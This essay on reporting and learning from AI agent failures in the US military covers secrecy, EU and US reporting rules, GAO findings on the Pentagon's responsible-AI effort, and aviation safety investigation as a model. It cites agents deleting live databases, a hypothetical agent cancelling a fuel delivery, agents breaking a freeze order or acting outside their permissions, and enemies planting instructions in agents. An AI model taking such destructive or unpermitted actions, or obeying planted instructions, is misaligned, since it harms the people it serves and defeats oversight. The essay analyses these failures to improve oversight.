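Publicity doesn't guarantee learning either. Nine months after the Replit deletion became famous, PocketOS's hosting company still let software delete live data instantly, and an agent deleted PocketOS's database. After a public failure, other operators still have to check whether their own systems have the same weakness.

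### Where a lesson gets lost

Suppose an AI supply agent on a classified network reads a blank field in a fuel request as zero and cancels a battalion's delivery. A clerk notices and reorders the fuel. The error is easy to describe, but several barriers make it hard for anyone else to learn from it.

The first is the log, which shows what the model received and which tool calls it made. It also shows where the battalion is and how much fuel it has, so it is as secret as the plan it came from. A technician who could explain the error may not be allowed to open the log.

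The company that supplied the agent may not be able to see the log either. War on the Rocks reports that a security clearance takes most of a year, and that an engineer can't start meaningful work without one. Suppliers release new models every few months, so the unit may have replaced the model by the time an engineer is cleared to read about its mistake. Large suppliers presumably have some cleared engineers already. But on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, and each needs cleared engineers.

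Companies also keep secrets from the military. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. The unit may therefore have a log it can't interpret, which the company could interpret but doesn't have.

Secrecy also keeps other units from learning about a failure. People with clearances see secrets only if they need them for their work. A neighbouring division that uses the same agent needs to know about the agent's failure, but it may not be told because it has no obvious need to know about one battalion's fuel.

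A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how secrecy lets an error repeat. Suppose 50 units run this agent, each would meet the blank-field error about once a year, and a unit that has met it corrects its own copy. If the first unit to meet the error warns the others within two weeks, about two more units will have made the same mistake by then. If the warning takes 84 days, as in the Medicare case, about ten more will have. If no unit warns another, all 50 will eventually make it.

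Researchers outside the military can't count such errors or the systems that might make them. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) notes that the Defense Department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must compile. Toh and Ayoub write that the military's own inventories are secret, though its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects by 2023. KJZZ reports that more than 300 projects are now being built with AI. The two figures probably rest on different definitions, but outsiders can't confirm that.

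Most of this secrecy protects the fuel plan, and the lesson could be shared without revealing the plan. The clerk's unit could reproduce the error with an invented battalion on an unclassified computer and send that version to the supplier. Intelligence agencies already do something similar with "tear lines", which mark off a less secret version of a report that more people may read.

A tear line doesn't help when the failure can't be described without revealing the secret. A useful account of the ship error would include what the manifest listed and how the chatbot misread it, which would also reveal to China what US intelligence had collected.

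### Which reporting duties cover military agents

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known reporting duty. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, companies will have to report serious incidents with those systems to a national regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of them. High-risk systems include software that helps run critical infrastructure.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company uses them. Suppose a company sells the same power-management software to a city and to an air base, and installs a separate copy at each. If the software causes a serious outage in the city, the company has to tell the regulator, but the Act doesn't require it to report an identical outage at the base. A government can still set reporting rules for its own forces, but those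 reports would probably stay inside the defence ministry. Lessons are therefore more likely to pass from civilian users to the military than the other way.

The United States has no general duty to report AI incidents from which the military could be exempt. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's briefing, states that no federal programme comprehensively monitors such incidents. Some older military rules would still apply to an agent's errors, because the armed forces must report serious accidents and possible violations of the law of war, whatever caused them. These rules would cover an aircraft crash or a strike on a hospital, but could easily exclude an agent's false report that somebody catches in time.

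In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed that the defence secretary name an official to collect, track and analyse reports of AI incidents from troops, civilian staff and contractors. The proposal is part of the annual defence policy bill. An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably cause it, or operates outside its approved limits. Under this definition, the ship report should count, although nobody was hurt, and so should an agent that breaks a freeze order. Wiley Rein points out that the draft doesn't make clear who would have to report.

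The programme isn't law. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had already failed to agree to start debating its own version. In mid-November, after the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the bill's future uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that lawmakers were circulating further additions to the bill, most of them about computer chips, and that more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to look into why AI systems malfunction. Caucus members could ask the Pentagon about an incident only if they knew about it.

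### Three people out of ten

The Pentagon already had plans to collect information on its own AI failures. The Department of Defense (2022) published a plan for responsible AI with 64 efforts. One required the officials in charge of responsible AI in each part of the department to report at least once a year on how systems had failed and what reduced the risk. Another called for giving users and developers ways to raise concerns.

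In November 2023 the department listed an "AI Incident Repository" among its tools, to store records of incidents and failures for review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that the repository was still in development and staff could not use it yet. In the meantime the department's toolkit linked to the public AI Incident Database, which mostly covers civilian systems. The department does not seem to have announced that its own repository has opened.

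GAO's report of 14 October 2026 found 29 of the 64 efforts unfinished, but a training guide and a system for reporting failures each count as one effort. The details about staff and meetings are more informative than the total.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department are supposed to compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Military Times reports that four parts of the department had difficulties during those months that closer collaboration could have eased, and that six of the ten surveyed wanted to share more resources and practices. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says one such difficulty was that people read the same guidance differently. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often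 it meets, although the 2022 plan called for one.

Officials said that the division that runs the council had only three of its ten posts filled and was unlikely to hire while their office was being reorganised. War on the Rocks reports that the division lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order just as it began building clearer testing procedures. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability of military AI one of its four pillars, but didn't name an office responsible for it.

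GAO's survey also found that three of ten project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after fielding. If nobody does, a failure may leave no record to classify or share. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI tenets. Those tenets appear in a memo, not a binding instruction, GAO's Alissa Czyz told the broadcaster NPR. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is a reasonably good sign because it means someone looked. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department.

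The department accepted GAO's recommendations on the charter and the staff but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared. After an earlier review, it had also agreed with GAO to collect lessons from its AI purchases systematically, which should help future buyers more than the people who use the systems.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", and he complained about committees that take months or years. Some committees do waste time, but the department also loses time if four parts of it each work through a problem alone because the council isn't meeting.

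### The case for keeping weaknesses secret

An armed force has good reason not to publish its failures, because an enemy can use them. If a headquarters announced that its image software misses one vehicle in three under a certain kind of netting, the enemy would know to use that netting.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for attacks on agents. A closed network keeps an enemy from seeing whether a planted instruction worked, but a published incident report would reveal which wording had worked, and the enemy could use it again before the headquarters had fixed anything.

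Civilian software firms handle this problem by delaying publication. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, and the company gets a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before the researcher publishes. This works less well for language models. A company can completely fix a flaw in ordinary code, but training a model to resist a type of hidden instruction usually makes the attack work less often without stopping it entirely. An enemy could still exploit the weakness long after the 90 days are up.

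Keeping a weakness secret helps less when it is in a commercial model, because an enemy can rent the model and test it. A headquarters has more reason to keep its own additions secret, such as its instructions to the model, its sources and the point at which it calls in a human. Ordinary accidents are often harmless to reveal. For example, an enemy gains little from knowing that an agent reads a blank in a fuel request as zero, unless the enemy can also tamper with the requests.

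None of this justifies hiding a failure from other units on the same side. Wider circulation increases the chance of a leak, and a warning to all 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil would be practically public. But most of them need only an instruction, such as "write 0, never leave the fuel field blank", so the explanation can be limited to the few people who need it to configure the agents.

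### How military aviation shares its accidents

Military aviation has faced the same conflict between secrecy and learning for decades. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally runs two separate investigations. A safety board tries to find out why the accident happened in order to prevent similar ones. A second board prepares an account for the public, the families, and any legal or disciplinary action.

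Witnesses may speak to the safety board under a promise of confidentiality. The Air Force may use what they say only to prevent accidents, not to punish the witnesses. A mechanic can therefore admit to skipping an inspection. The second board gets the physical evidence, such as maintenance records and flight data, but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview witnesses again. If it finds out about the skipped inspection on its own, the mechanic can still face discipline.

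The promise of confidentiality also covers manufacturers, and it has survived a challenge in the Supreme Court. A pilot was severely injured when he ejected from a failing aircraft in 1973, and he sued the companies that had made his escape equipment. The companies asked for the confidential statements from the safety investigation. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the court let the Air Force withhold them. The Air Force had argued that witnesses would stop being frank if their words could be used in a lawsuit.

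The safety board's findings then go to the units that fly the same aircraft, and named offices have to respond to its recommendations. The Air Force also collects confidential reports about mistakes that caused no accident and analyses routine flight recordings for risky patterns that no pilot reported. The public sees little of this, but the services publish their accident rates per 100,000 flight hours.

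Those rates have fallen greatly since the late 1940s. Better engines, training and navigation explain much of the fall, so nobody can say how much protected reporting contributed. But a commission set up by Congress reported in 2020 that military aviation accidents had killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft between 2013 and 2018, and that the services recorded their accidents inconsistently. Critics add that a confidential inquiry can shield commanders from embarrassment, and that families may never hear everything the safety board heard.

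### What an equivalent for agents would need

Plane crash investigators start with the flight recorder. The equivalent for an AI agent is its log, which should also record the agent's permissions at the time and the exact version of the model. The agent must not have permission to delete the log.

Aviation authorities decide which accidents to investigate mainly by injuries and repair costs. That would be the wrong test for agents because it would miss failures like the ship report, which caused no injuries or damage. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent acts outside its permissions, staff have to restore data that it changed, or a false statement from a model reaches a commander.

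People who report their own mistakes would need protection, which would be difficult to offer in the ship case. The analyst might admit to letting the chatbot read the manifest and never checking it, if the admission could not end a career. But suppose the analyst had also pasted classified text into a commercial chatbot. Extending protection to that would weaken a rule that protects secrets, but without it the analyst might not report any of the episode. The civilian reporting system that NASA runs for pilots protects people who report inadvertent violations, but not crimes. A similar system would protect the analyst for failing to check the chatbot's answer, but might not cover the leak.

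The bill in Congress says only that someone who reports in good faith will not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". A company could still lose its contract over the failure it reported if the Pentagon had other evidence. Wiley Rein, which advises contractors, suggests that some may become more hesitant to show the government unfinished models. The bill may therefore need a stronger promise, like the Air Force's promise to use what witnesses tell a safety board only to prevent accidents.

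The three people in the Responsible AI Division could not investigate failures across hundreds of thousands of agents. The department could ask each supplier to keep a few engineers with security clearances, so that an inquiry can start within days. It could then send a short warning, without locations or unit names, to everyone in every service who configures agents on the same model.

Voluntary reports would miss more failures in this field than in aviation, because a crash is hard to overlook but people may never notice a wrong date in a maintenance file. Reviewers would therefore need to read a random sample of ordinary sessions, much as the Air Force studies uneventful flights.

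Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, while an AI model may be replaced within months. A warning that one model misreads blank fields could be out of date by the time it arrives, but a warning that agents can cancel a fuel delivery without a signature stays useful after the model changes. Investigators should therefore look first at permissions.

The department could still publish the number of serious errors per 100,000 sessions, broken down by what the agents could change. An enemy would learn little from this about how to cause such errors, and researchers would finally have a military rate to compare with the civilian record.
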